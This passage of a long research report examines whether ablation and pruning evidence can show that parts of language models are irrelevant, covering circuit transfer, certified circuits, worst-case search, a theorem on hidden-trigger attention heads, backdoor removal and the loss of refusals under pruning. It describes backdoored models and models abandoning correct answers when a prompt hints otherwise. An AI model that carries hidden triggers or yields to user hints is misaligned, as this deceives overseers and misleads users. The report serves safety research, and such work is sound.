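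Many heads in Llama 2-7B apparently depend on context in this way. The researchers chose head 25 because the condition that activates it is easy to describe, but other heads may have subtler conditions. Anyone building a test set would need to know those conditions to include the right kind of text.

Whether a finding that heads are inactive holds on other inputs also depends on how the researcher identifies those heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set a threshold on attention to the first token so that 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model counted as inactive on each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, these heads were mostly in late layers and made up over 60% of layer 23. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, many were in early layers, and they made up over half of layer 3. When the researchers instead used a score based on the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer,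 each layer's percentage of inactive heads was similar across the three benchmarks. That consistency is an improvement, but two benchmarks can have the same percentage of inactive heads in a layer without having the same inactive heads.

### Circuits on other versions of a task

Circuits often fail even when only the wording or difficulty of the task changes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences or putting those sentences in the passive. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

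The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. The results differed a lot by task. For completing a repeated sequence, both circuits worked on the other variant in all nine pairs.

One of the worst failures involved prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 1 means matching the full model, and 0 means doing no better than the model with the whole circuit ablated. Discarding everything outside this circuit would therefore remove most of what the model needs to answer a nearly identical question.

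A second experiment suggests a partial remedy. When Rai and colleagues mixed box questions and addition problems in equal parts, the method returned one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit chosen using addition alone had scored −0.17 on boxes. Rai and colleagues regard combining the two mechanisms as a defect, because the result looks like a single mechanism. For an irrelevance claim, though, the circuit should include both. A researcher who wants a claim to cover several kinds of input should put all of them in the data used to choose the circuit, and accept a circuit that is harder to interpret.

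### Simplified models and learned features

The same thing happens when researchers discard directions inside a component instead of whole components. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with 32-dimensional internal vectors to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then reduced the queries and keys in the second attention layer to their main directions. On new sentences with familiar bracket patterns, keeping as few as four dimensions gave almost exactly the original model's predictions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

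The other directions were therefore irrelevant on one distribution but needed on another. Choosing the four dimensions from a sample of training sentences may explain some of the failure, but simplifications that use no data can fail too. With the head forced to attend to a single token, the simplified model matched the original everywhere except on nesting deeper than any in the training data, where it did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested models trained on Java on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were smaller where several nearby clues supported the same prediction.

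Failing to find a mechanism in a simplified stand-in for a model does not show that the model lacks it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers a researcher who builds such a stand-in, searches it for circuits involved in deception and finds none. This result shows only that the search found none in the stand-in. The original model could produce the same outputs by a different mechanism.

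Learned features can also miss part of the activations on new inputs. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Suppose every activation in training lies along one direction, so a dictionary with only that direction reconstructs them perfectly. If the activations on new text lie along a line 30 degrees away, the dictionary misses a quarter of their squared length, since $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$. No feature represents the missing part, so a researcher could ablate every feature in turn without testing it.

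In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far the subspace a model uses on new text rotates away from the one its dictionary covers. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B on recent web text, financial filings and prompts meant to induce hallucinations. They prove that the extra loss grows with the square of the distance between the two subspaces. To repair the dictionary, they rotate it toward the new subspace and refit it, which requires about 2,000 activations from the new text and takes less than three seconds.

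To check whether the features still identified what the model relied on, they removed the 32 strongest and measured how far the model's score for its prediction fell. For GPT-2 on the hallucination prompts, the normalized drop was 0.74 with the old dictionary and 0.96 with the repaired one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.794. Rotation isn't the whole explanation, since closing the gap completely without refitting lowered GPT-2's figure to 0.44. The repair also needs a sample of the new text, so it can't prepare a dictionary for an unforeseen shift.

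### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that sounds like the answer to all this. Their starting point is that replacing a few example images of a crocodile with other crocodiles can change which components a method selects for the crocodile circuit. Their procedure works with any circuit-finding method:

1. Take a set of examples and delete each one with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ (0.6 in the main image experiments).
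2. Run the method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Certify a component as in the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs (here 95%), and as out if the method omits it that often. Otherwise, abstain.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

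$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

This follows from comparing two datasets that differ in $r$ examples. If the random deletions remove all $r$ of them, which has probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the remaining examples are the same and the method gives the same circuit. A component's share of the votes can therefore differ by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$ between the two datasets. If its share is above $\tau$ on one dataset, it stays above one half on the other as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, so the majority doesn't flip.

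With the settings above, $r$ is 1. Tolerating five changes at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is feasible only with a large dataset. Anani and colleagues reached an $r$ of 59 in their most favorable case.

In one study, researchers used ordinary ImageNet photographs to find circuits for 100 classes in the image classifier ResNet-101. They then set everything outside each circuit to zero and tested the circuit on other image collections, without searching for a new one.

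| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other damage) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (unfamiliar kinds of image) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits hold up much better than the ordinary ones, and they are smaller. But the ImageNet-A result counts against the claim that the discarded channels are irrelevant. Zeroing about two-thirds of the channels raised accuracy from 7% to 94%, so those channels had been changing the answer on most of the images, mainly by pushing the model toward wrong answers.

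The accuracy figures are also easier to achieve than they look, because each circuit received only images of its own class. A network that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, so some of the improvement may come from a bias toward the right class.

Certified Circuits certifies that its selection of components is stable, which does not show that the discarded components are irrelevant. A method that always discarded a particular neuron, whatever the data, would be perfectly stable even if the neuron were essential. Unlike program slicing, Certified Circuits also leaves out undecided components. Anyone using it to look for irrelevant components should put these back and treat only the components whose exclusion was certified as candidates, which then need to be tested separately.

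In GPT-2, the certified circuit reached its best accuracy on ordinary Mary-and-John prompts with 13% of the model's connections, but it needed 49% on shifted prompts. More than a third of the connections therefore became useful for reaching peak accuracy only when the prompts changed.

### Searching for the worst input

Researchers can search for failures instead of waiting for a shift in inputs to expose them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values, then ranked the million pairs by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

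| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (naming the next parameter of a Python function) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst Mary-and-John prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace. One possible explanation is that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active for romantic objects. The data contained only eight objects, so it is unknown what would happen with others, such as the paper's example of an atomic bomb. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same prompt, which had a parameter named `file`. The circuit then tended to predict `file`, even though that name didn't appear in the original prompt.

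The Greater-Than circuit did better. Its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases. Its largest divergences also had an ordinary cause, since they came from pairs in which the original year was late in the century, so few completions were valid, and the replacement year was early, so nearly all were.

A list of worst cases is more useful than an average because it suggests what to test next. If the worst cases involve romantic objects, a researcher can write a few hundred more sentences about them and find out which discarded heads respond. However, the largest divergence found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. With 59 independent samples, the largest value exceeds the 95th percentile of the whole distribution with 95% confidence, which is the $3/n$ rule again, but no number of samples gives a similar guarantee for the true maximum. A search guided by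 gradients will usually find worse inputs than random sampling, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

### Why examples alone can't rule out a rare trigger

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that the number of examples needed to be certain that a model computes a given function can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Its theorem concerns a simplified transformer that reads $n$ bits, answers yes or no, and has heads that attend only to the highest-scoring positions. If some architecture of this kind can compute a function $f$, we can enlarge it by one attention head in the last layer and six coordinates in the residual stream. Then, for any $t$ up to $n$, it takes at least $2^t$ labeled examples to rule out every model of the enlarged architecture that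 computes something other than $f$.

The proof builds a large family of models that are each wrong in a different place. Any choice of $t$ input positions divides the inputs into $2^t$ blocks, one for each pattern of bits in those positions. Each block has its own model, whose extra head checks whether the input matches the block's pattern. Four of the new coordinates mark which positions match, which don't and which aren't involved, and the other two carry the result to the output. If the input matches, the model gives a fixed answer, chosen to be wrong on at least half the block. On all other inputs, it computes $f$ exactly.

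The blocks don't overlap, so one example can expose at most one of these models. Exposing all $2^t$ takes at least $2^t$ examples, which is about a trillion when $t = 40$.

In each of these models, the added head is irrelevant on every input outside its own block. With $t = 20$, the block contains about one input in a million, so 1,000 random prompts would miss it 99.9% of the time. A researcher who ablated the head on those prompts would usually see no change and could easily declare it irrelevant.

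Tolerating some errors helps only if the limit is a percentage of inputs. Guaranteeing that a model is wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs takes a manageable number of examples, as the $3/n$ rule suggests. But 0.1% of all 40-bit inputs is over a billion inputs, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

The researchers also looked for this in models that nobody had tampered with. They trained 150 transformers to check sums of two 12-bit numbers. All 150 passed the training and validation checks without an error, but 44 then made mistakes on held-out sums, and 40 of those shared no mistakes with one another. With 10-bit numbers, ten models made mistakes. Ten well-chosen sums would reveal a mistake in each of the ten, but random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

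The theorem is a worst-case result, and it limits only testing that looks at outputs. It shows that deceptive models exist within the enlarged architecture, but not that training often produces them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that the biases of training could make certification easier. They also suggest using a model's intermediate computations or counterexamples from a trusted verifier. Someone who could read the weights of the head in the proof would find the trigger pattern there. Likewise, one line of arithmetic was enough to dismiss the ReLU neuron that needed a sum above 2.5, without any test inputs.

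This reply is a valid answer to the theorem, but it helps less than it seems to, because bounds computed from a language model's weights are usually too loose to show that a component is irrelevant. Reading the weights helps most when a component is simple enough for someone to work out what activates it.

### What each kind of claim survives

| Claim | New inputs it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
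| No path to the output | Any input | A change to the network's connections |
| Proof over a region | Any inputs in the region, in any proportion, including an attacker's | The first input outside the region |
| Statistical bound from random prompts | The same distribution, or one in which no prompt is more than $w$ times as likely | Prompts that could not have appeared in the test |
| Small average on one prompt template | Little beyond the template | New wording, objects or length |

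The average *absolute* change over a whole template limits how many of that template's prompts can exceed the tolerance. If the average is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1, at most a tenth of the prompts can change by more than 0.1.

A proof guarantees nothing outside the input region it covers. The neuron with the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ never activates while both inputs are between 0 and 1. If the range widens to [0, 1.5], the sum can reach 0.5. The neuron then activates whenever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2.5, which covers about 5.6% of the wider square, so deleting it is no longer safe.

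Random tests in the original square would have missed this too, however many were run. But the arithmetic in the proof also shows that the neuron stays off as long as neither input exceeds 1.25, so a program can check every input against that limit before using the smaller network. There is no comparable check for whether an input resembles the tested prompts.

### After later fine-tuning

All four kinds of claim concern a model with fixed weights. Developers often train a model further after someone has analyzed it, and this can make a component relevant even if the inputs stay the same. Further training cannot create a path that the architecture rules out, but it can create one that is missing only because a weight happens to be zero.

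Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models switch from a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did this less in chat format, partly because it seldom answered correctly there. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. After that, it switched at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads to the outputs they produce without the hint undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%.

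Someone who had tested those eight heads on the base model in chat format would have found few changed answers for them to explain, and might have declared them irrelevant. Tests in plain text would have made that mistake less likely, since most of the base models already followed hints in that format.

Comparing the heads' weights before and after training wouldn't have helped much. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base models' query and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned models, the behavior barely changed. The difference apparently lies in what the rest of the model sends to the heads, so a component can become relevant while its own weights stay nearly the same. Placing eight generic dialogue turns before the question had a similar effect without training, raising the rate at which the base model gave in from 22% to 69% on a selected set of questions.

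Fine-tuning can also replace much of a circuit. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and then searched for the circuit again. After two passes through the data, 59.0% of the original circuit's 297 heads remained under supervised training and 72.5% under reinforcement learning. The new circuits had about 265 and 296 heads, so each must have gained roughly 80 to 110 heads from outside the old one, around a third of the heads that an analysis before fine-tuning would have declared irrelevant. Some of this turnover may come from the search method, which could give different circuits even for an unchanged model, and the study covers only one model.

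Claims about connections probably stop being true sooner than claims about components. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks that the models had been bad at. On three of the tasks, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, however, found almost the same distribution of head scores in base models and their fine-tuned versions, and concluded that fine-tuning largely preserves how heads behave. But the distribution would also look the same if one head went dormant and another became active in its place. Finding out whether a particular head is still irrelevant requires repeating the test on the fine-tuned model.

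## Evidence needed before pruning a safety-relevant mechanism

Engineers prune safety-relevant parts of a model for two different reasons. One is to save compute by removing a part that seems irrelevant to safe behavior. The other is to remove a harmful mechanism, in the belief that nothing else in the model produces the harm. Both involve setting weights to zero, but evidence that justifies one may be useless for justifying the other.

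### What each decision has to establish

Let $R$ be the set of components to remove and $D$ the domain. Let $s(x)$ measure how safely the model behaves on input $x$ and $h(x)$ how harmful its answer is, with the subscript $-R$ for the same measurements after removal. Removing $R$ to save compute is justified if

$$s_{-R}(x) \ge s(x) - \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

This is an irrelevance claim about what goes. It is one-sided, since nobody minds if the model becomes safer. Removing $R$ to get rid of a harm is justified if

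$$h_{-R}(x) \le \eta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where $\eta$ is the most harm that anyone is prepared to accept. This is a claim about what *stays*, because none of the remaining components, alone or together, may produce the harm. In the language of circuit search, $R$ has to be a blocking set for the harm.

Suppose component A produces the harmful answers to 90% of forbidden requests and component B produces the other 10%. Removing A makes harmful answers much rarer, which proves that A mattered. But anyone who finds the requests that activate B will still get harmful answers every time.

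An engineer who prunes to save compute should keep any part whose role is unclear, but one who prunes to remove a harm has to treat such a part as a possible source of that harm. A neuron that stays inactive in every test could be a rarely needed safeguard or a rarely triggered fault. If nobody can tell which, neither keeping nor deleting it is the cautious choice, and protection has to come from outside the model, for example from a filter on its answers.

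| Evidence | When the aim is to save compute | When the aim is to remove a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the part changes nothing in tests | Supports removal on the tested inputs | Suggests the wrong part, or a backup |
| Removing the part makes harmful answers rarer | Supports removal only if refusals and useful answers hold up | Shows that the part contributed, not that nothing else does |
| A search for the worst input finds nothing | No known request that only the pruned model answers harmfully | No known request that still produces the harm |
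| Retraining after removal changes the behavior | May repair lost refusals | May bring the harm back |

### What pruning does to refusals

Most pruning aims to save compute, but several studies have measured how it affects a model's refusals of harmful requests. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They used Wanda, the method that slightly improved Gemma's math scores in Felicio's comparison. They tested the pruned models on a benchmark of 420 harmful inputs and had another language model judge whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

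| Weights removed | Coherent refusals | Incoherent output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Genuine refusals fell sharply as the share of weights removed rose from 30% to 50%. Compliance fell too, but with half the weights removed, the model was incoherent on more than a fifth of the inputs. Counting only harmful answers would therefore wrongly suggest that pruning had made the model safer.

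Removing whole layers, including their attention heads and MLPs, can do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small language models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, which is a common sign that a layer isn't doing much. The share of unsafe prompts that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%, and the models lost nearly all their ability to solve math problems and call software tools. The amount a layer changed the residual stream's direction was therefore a poor guide to whether the models could do without it.

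Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to repair the damage. Dhoka and colleagues found that this can restore a safety score without restoring the safety. Their score was the average of two rates, the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the retraining mixtures contained no safety examples at all, and it gave this result:

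| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Pruned and retrained | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The score hardly changed, although the model refused only about half as many unsafe prompts as before. The original was far too cautious, refusing more than half of the harmless prompts, so some people might prefer the retrained version, but the change is still relevant to safety. When the retraining data did include safety examples, the model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. An irrelevance claim about refusals should therefore set separate tolerances for the refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts.

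The measurement can also be wrong. Dhoka and colleagues used a program that counted a response as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near the beginning. It initially missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which one of the models used. The corrected program agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 sampled responses. That is accurate enough to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 97% to 50%, but not to show that removing a component changes fewer than one refusal in a thousand.

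### Thirty components that mattered no more than random ones

Elluru and colleagues also tested whether a few components were responsible for LLaVA's refusals. They ranked components by how strongly patching them affected refusal, labeled the top 30 "safety-critical", and pruned only those, to 50% sparsity. The model then genuinely refused 32.5% of the inputs. When they pruned 30 random components instead, the rate averaged 32.6% over ten trials, a difference far from statistically significant.

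Pruning the 30 components lowered the refusal rate by 6.5 percentage points from the unpruned model's 39.0%, so they should not be declared irrelevant to refusal. The null result compares one kind of damage with another, and it would look the same if every component in the model mattered equally. The figures are roughly consistent with that possibility, since pruning the other 51 components lowered the rate by 11.3 points, and both drops are about 0.22 points per component.

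The comparison also had less contrast than it seems. If the random sets were drawn from all 81 components (the 30 plus the other 51), each contained about 11 of the 30 "safety-critical" components on average. The experiment also apparently removed only some of each component's weights. Wanda keeps the weights that contribute most on typical inputs, so each component could have kept much of its function.

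The benchmark also limited what the test could detect. In 150 of the 420 cases, the harmful content is in the image and the question is neutral. The unpruned model typically describes the image instead of refusing, so most of these cases could not show whether pruning removes refusals.

Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread over many middle layers, which tolerate some damage but not a lot. That conclusion is reasonable, and it is nearly the opposite of irrelevance. To test irrelevance, a researcher would set the 30 components to zero, run the model on the roughly 160 inputs that the original model refuses, and count how many refusals disappear compared with *no* removal.

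### Protecting safety while pruning

If pruning damages refusals, one response is to change which parts of the model the method protects. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies probe pruning, which decides which parts of a model to skip as prompts arrive. The modified method checks whether the prompts resemble known harmful ones and, if so, keeps more of the parts it associates with safe behavior. With 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% under ordinary probe pruning and 32% under random pruning. The refusal rate on Gemma-3-12B was 13% higher than under ordinary probe pruning. On Qwen2.5-14B it was apparently 37% higher, though the paper's text attributes that figure to Llama.

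This is a clear improvement, but pruning still affects safety. Patel and colleagues report that, at the same level of pruning, the safer method matched the unpruned Llama model's decisions 74% of the time. If the irrelevance claim is that the model makes the same decision on every prompt, it is false for about a quarter of the test prompts. The method also depends on recognizing harmful prompts when they arrive, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some. But it skips parts as the model runs rather than deleting them, so an engineer who discovers a problem can turn the pruning off.

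Another response is to change the model so that safety depends less on any small group of parts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, did this for four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. During extra safety training, they switched off neurons that the models relied on for refusals, so that the models had to learn to refuse in other ways, and restored the neurons at the end. They measured harm on a scale from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1. After deliberate removal of safety-related neurons, the original models scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and the retrained ones between 0.11 and 0.33. Tripling the rounds of removal raised the retrained models' scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

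The effect seems to come from the temporary removal. For Gemma-2-2B, the full method gave a score of 0.23, compared with 0.52 for the same training without the removal and 0.50 for training with random neurons switched off. General abilities changed little, and three of the four models refused no more harmless prompts than before. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't directly measure how widely safety was spread or consider attackers who retrain the model.

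Spreading safety across several components should make a model more tolerant of careless pruning, but it also makes irrelevance harder to judge, because testing one component at a time reveals less. As in the OR circuit, an engineer who tests each route to a refusal separately could declare them all irrelevant and delete the whole safeguard.

### Removing a harmful mechanism

Removing a harmful mechanism can look like an easier case, because the experiment gives a large positive result instead of a null one. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero greatly reduced its harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The reduction held across several techniques for getting around refusals. Weights chosen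 using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech, when removed. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect.

That is strong evidence that these weights contribute to harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues describe the result as showing "necessity but not sufficiency", since a model with only these weights left doesn't work at all. But deciding that the pruned model is safe requires something else, namely that the remaining weights can't produce the harm. Further training on a few harmful examples largely brought it back, so the knowledge was still there. (The recovery was only partial. Some of the retrained models' answers had the form of harmful content but no usable substance.)

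The evidence needed before pruning a safety-relevant mechanism depends on who can change the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and nobody outside can retrain it, the claim that the mechanism is irrelevant only has to hold for all possible prompts, and pruning may be worthwhile. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so the claim has to hold for every model that a modest amount of retraining could produce. Testing only the pruned model cannot establish that.

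Pruning also made the models follow instructions less well, refuse too often, and turn down more harmless questions about financial advice. The removed weights were therefore also relevant to behavior that nobody wanted to change. Orgad and colleagues say their results provide insight, not a defense ready to deploy.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a similar success, with refusals rising from 55.7% to 93.2% on one dataset. It also reports that the model predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well after pruning as before, and interprets this as a sign that the model's understanding was intact. This is good for usefulness, but it is also a reason not to assume that pruning removed the model's ability to do harm.

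The idea of pruning to remove unwanted behavior is older than current language models. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, removed backdoors by deleting the neurons that were least active on ordinary inputs and then briefly retraining the network on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in a face recognition network, from 77% to 2% in a speech network, and from 99% to 29% in a traffic sign network, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. (The traffic sign figure counts any wrong answer as a success, so it was harder to reduce.)

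Liu and colleagues tested only image and speech networks, and they wrote that they couldn't guarantee their defense would hold against later attacks. They deleted idle neurons because those neurons could contain a hidden fault, but an idle neuron could also be a safeguard against rare inputs. Deleting it would then remove the safeguard, and tests on ordinary inputs would look equally good. Whoever trains a model can also influence which parts look unused, so inactivity in tests is weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source.

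### Unused code in aircraft

Aviation engineers have long had to decide what to do with code that no test exercises. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, developers write tests from the software's requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests run. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for this work, gives four possible explanations for code that never ran:

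- **A missing requirement.** The code does something essential that nobody wrote down. The developer adds the requirement and tests for it.
- **A missing test.** A requirement covers the code, but no test does. The developer adds the test.
- **Dead code.** The code serves no requirement. The developer removes it.
- **Deactivated code.** The code is there for some other configuration. The developer may keep it, but has to show that it can't run by accident.

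Only one of the four leads to removal. NASA's software handbook likewise recommends removing dead code where possible, but an ISO/IEC working document on programming languages lists legitimate reasons for code that appears dead. For example, defensive code may run only after a hardware failure, so it would look useless in any test that didn't simulate one.

A component that does nothing in safety tests may still matter for safety. The developer may have forgotten to list a behavior, such as refusing in the middle of a long conversation, or may have listed it without writing prompts that test it. An attention head might also matter only under unusual pressure from a user, much as defensive code matters only when something goes wrong. It would be sensible to rule out these explanations before treating the component as irrelevant.

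But the analogy to code coverage fails in at least three ways. One is that most programs skip some of their code on any given input, so measuring which code runs is informative, whereas an ordinary transformer runs every head on every prompt. Coverage of heads is therefore always 100%, which doesn't help identify irrelevant ones.

Developers can also trace a line of code back to a requirement, because somebody wrote it for a purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine learning as producing functions from data instead of hard-coding them from requirements. No requirement therefore explains why a head is there.

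An engineer can often show that deactivated code won't run by reading the condition that guards it. The equivalent for an attention head would be a proof that it has no path to the output or that its effect stays within tolerance. Such proofs are rarely available for language models.

Aviation regulators are still working out what to require of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean have described a development cycle that checks the trained model and then separately checks the version that will run in the aircraft. Pruning would presumably happen between the two checks, so passing the first wouldn't be enough. Language models should likewise be checked again after pruning, in the version that will be deployed.

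Aviation does not yet have a finished rule for pruned networks that other fields could borrow. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to specific areas of aviation. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the page of a European standards group, lists a machine learning standard for aircraft as a draft due on December 31, 2026. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

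### A standard that rises with the cost of a mistake

A researcher who switches off a head for an afternoon shouldn't need the same evidence as a company that deletes it from a product. The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. One reasonable scale, in which each level also requires everything above it, would be:

| Action | Cost of false irrelevance | Evidence to add at this level |
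|---|---|---|
| Switching a component off in an experiment | A wrong conclusion, which a rerun can correct | A full statement of the claim, and ablation with zeros and at least one other replacement |
| Using a pruned copy internally | Wasted work and some bad answers to staff | Joint removal of everything on the list, and a retest on fresh prompts with separate limits for unsafe and harmless ones |
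| Serving a pruned model to the public | Harmful answers until someone notices | A worst-case search, a repeat of the original model's safety tests, monitoring, and a rehearsed way to restore the original |
| Publishing pruned weights, or building them into a device that can't be updated | Harm that nobody can take back | Proof where it is feasible, testing by outsiders, and a wide margin on every limit |

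Proof is at the last level because it usually takes a lot of work, but it can be useful at earlier levels too. Some computations can be proven unnecessary with very little work. For example, the last layer's output at earlier token positions cannot affect the next prediction, so an engineer can skip computing it without running any tests. If no proof is feasible at the last level, the cautious choice is to leave the component in.

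Being able to restore the original model limits the harm from a pruning mistake. Suppose a fault causes ten harmful answers a day. If monitoring detects it within a week and the original model is ready to take over, the total is at most about 70. If the pruned weights are public, the developer can't recall them, so the total has no limit. Monitoring that only counts refusals in live traffic would miss the loss of a safeguard that matters once in a million requests, so the developer should also keep testing the model with deliberately difficult prompts.

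### One head, from claim to cost

Consider an invented chat model with 8 billion parameters, served to the public by a company that keeps the original ready. An engineer proposes deleting head 9 in layer 20. The claim is:

> Zeroing the output of head 9 in layer 20 at every token position, while every other component runs normally, never turns a refusal into a harmful answer on an English request that the company's policy forbids.

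The engineer works through the standard and gets these results, all of them made up:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Zeros, 2,000 forbidden requests | No refusals lost |
| Average value, same requests | No refusals lost |
| Value from unrelated text, same requests | 3 lost, all late in long conversations |
| Zeros, 5,000 more requests late in long conversations | No refusals lost |
| Two other heads removed, then all three | 40 lost, then 55 |
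| Worst-case search | No lost refusal found |
| Attempted proof | Bounds too loose to be useful |
| Final model, 30,000 fresh forbidden requests from real use | No refusals lost, and no increase in refusals of harmless requests |

Two of these results matter even though the head passes. Giving the head a value from unrelated text disrupted three refusals, so the head can affect refusals. The engineer used this result to choose what to test next, and deleting the head caused no failures in those tests. Removing the head along with two others lost 15 more refusals than removing only those two, so the head partly backs them up. It can be removed only if the other two are kept, and the engineer should record this for whoever prunes the model next.

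With no failures in 30,000 requests on the last test, we can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the rate of lost refusals is below 0.01%. If users send a million forbidden requests a year, that bound allows up to 100 harmful answers that the original model would have refused.

The head has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.026% of the model. If running the model costs \$10 million a year and the cost falls in proportion to the weights removed, deleting the head saves about \$2,600 a year. If a lost refusal does \$1,000 of damage on average, the bound allows a loss of up to \$100,000. The true loss could well be zero, but if the engineer's best estimate is even a tenth of the bound, the expected loss is \$10,000, almost four times the saving. To bring the bound down to \$2,600, the engineer would need about 1.15 million clean requests, and running and checking them would probably cost more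 than keeping the head.

The \$1,000 figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Most harmful answers do little damage but a few could do an enormous amount, so the average depends on rare cases that nobody has good data on. The bound also doesn't account for attackers or changes in what users ask.

The result changes if the company removes many heads together. Pruning 300 similar heads would save nearly \$790,000 a year. If the model without all 300 passes the same test on 30,000 requests, the bound is still 100 lost refusals and \$100,000, because it is still one test of one model. The pruning would then be worthwhile on these numbers, but a model that has lost 300 heads is much less likely to pass.

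### Would anything pass?

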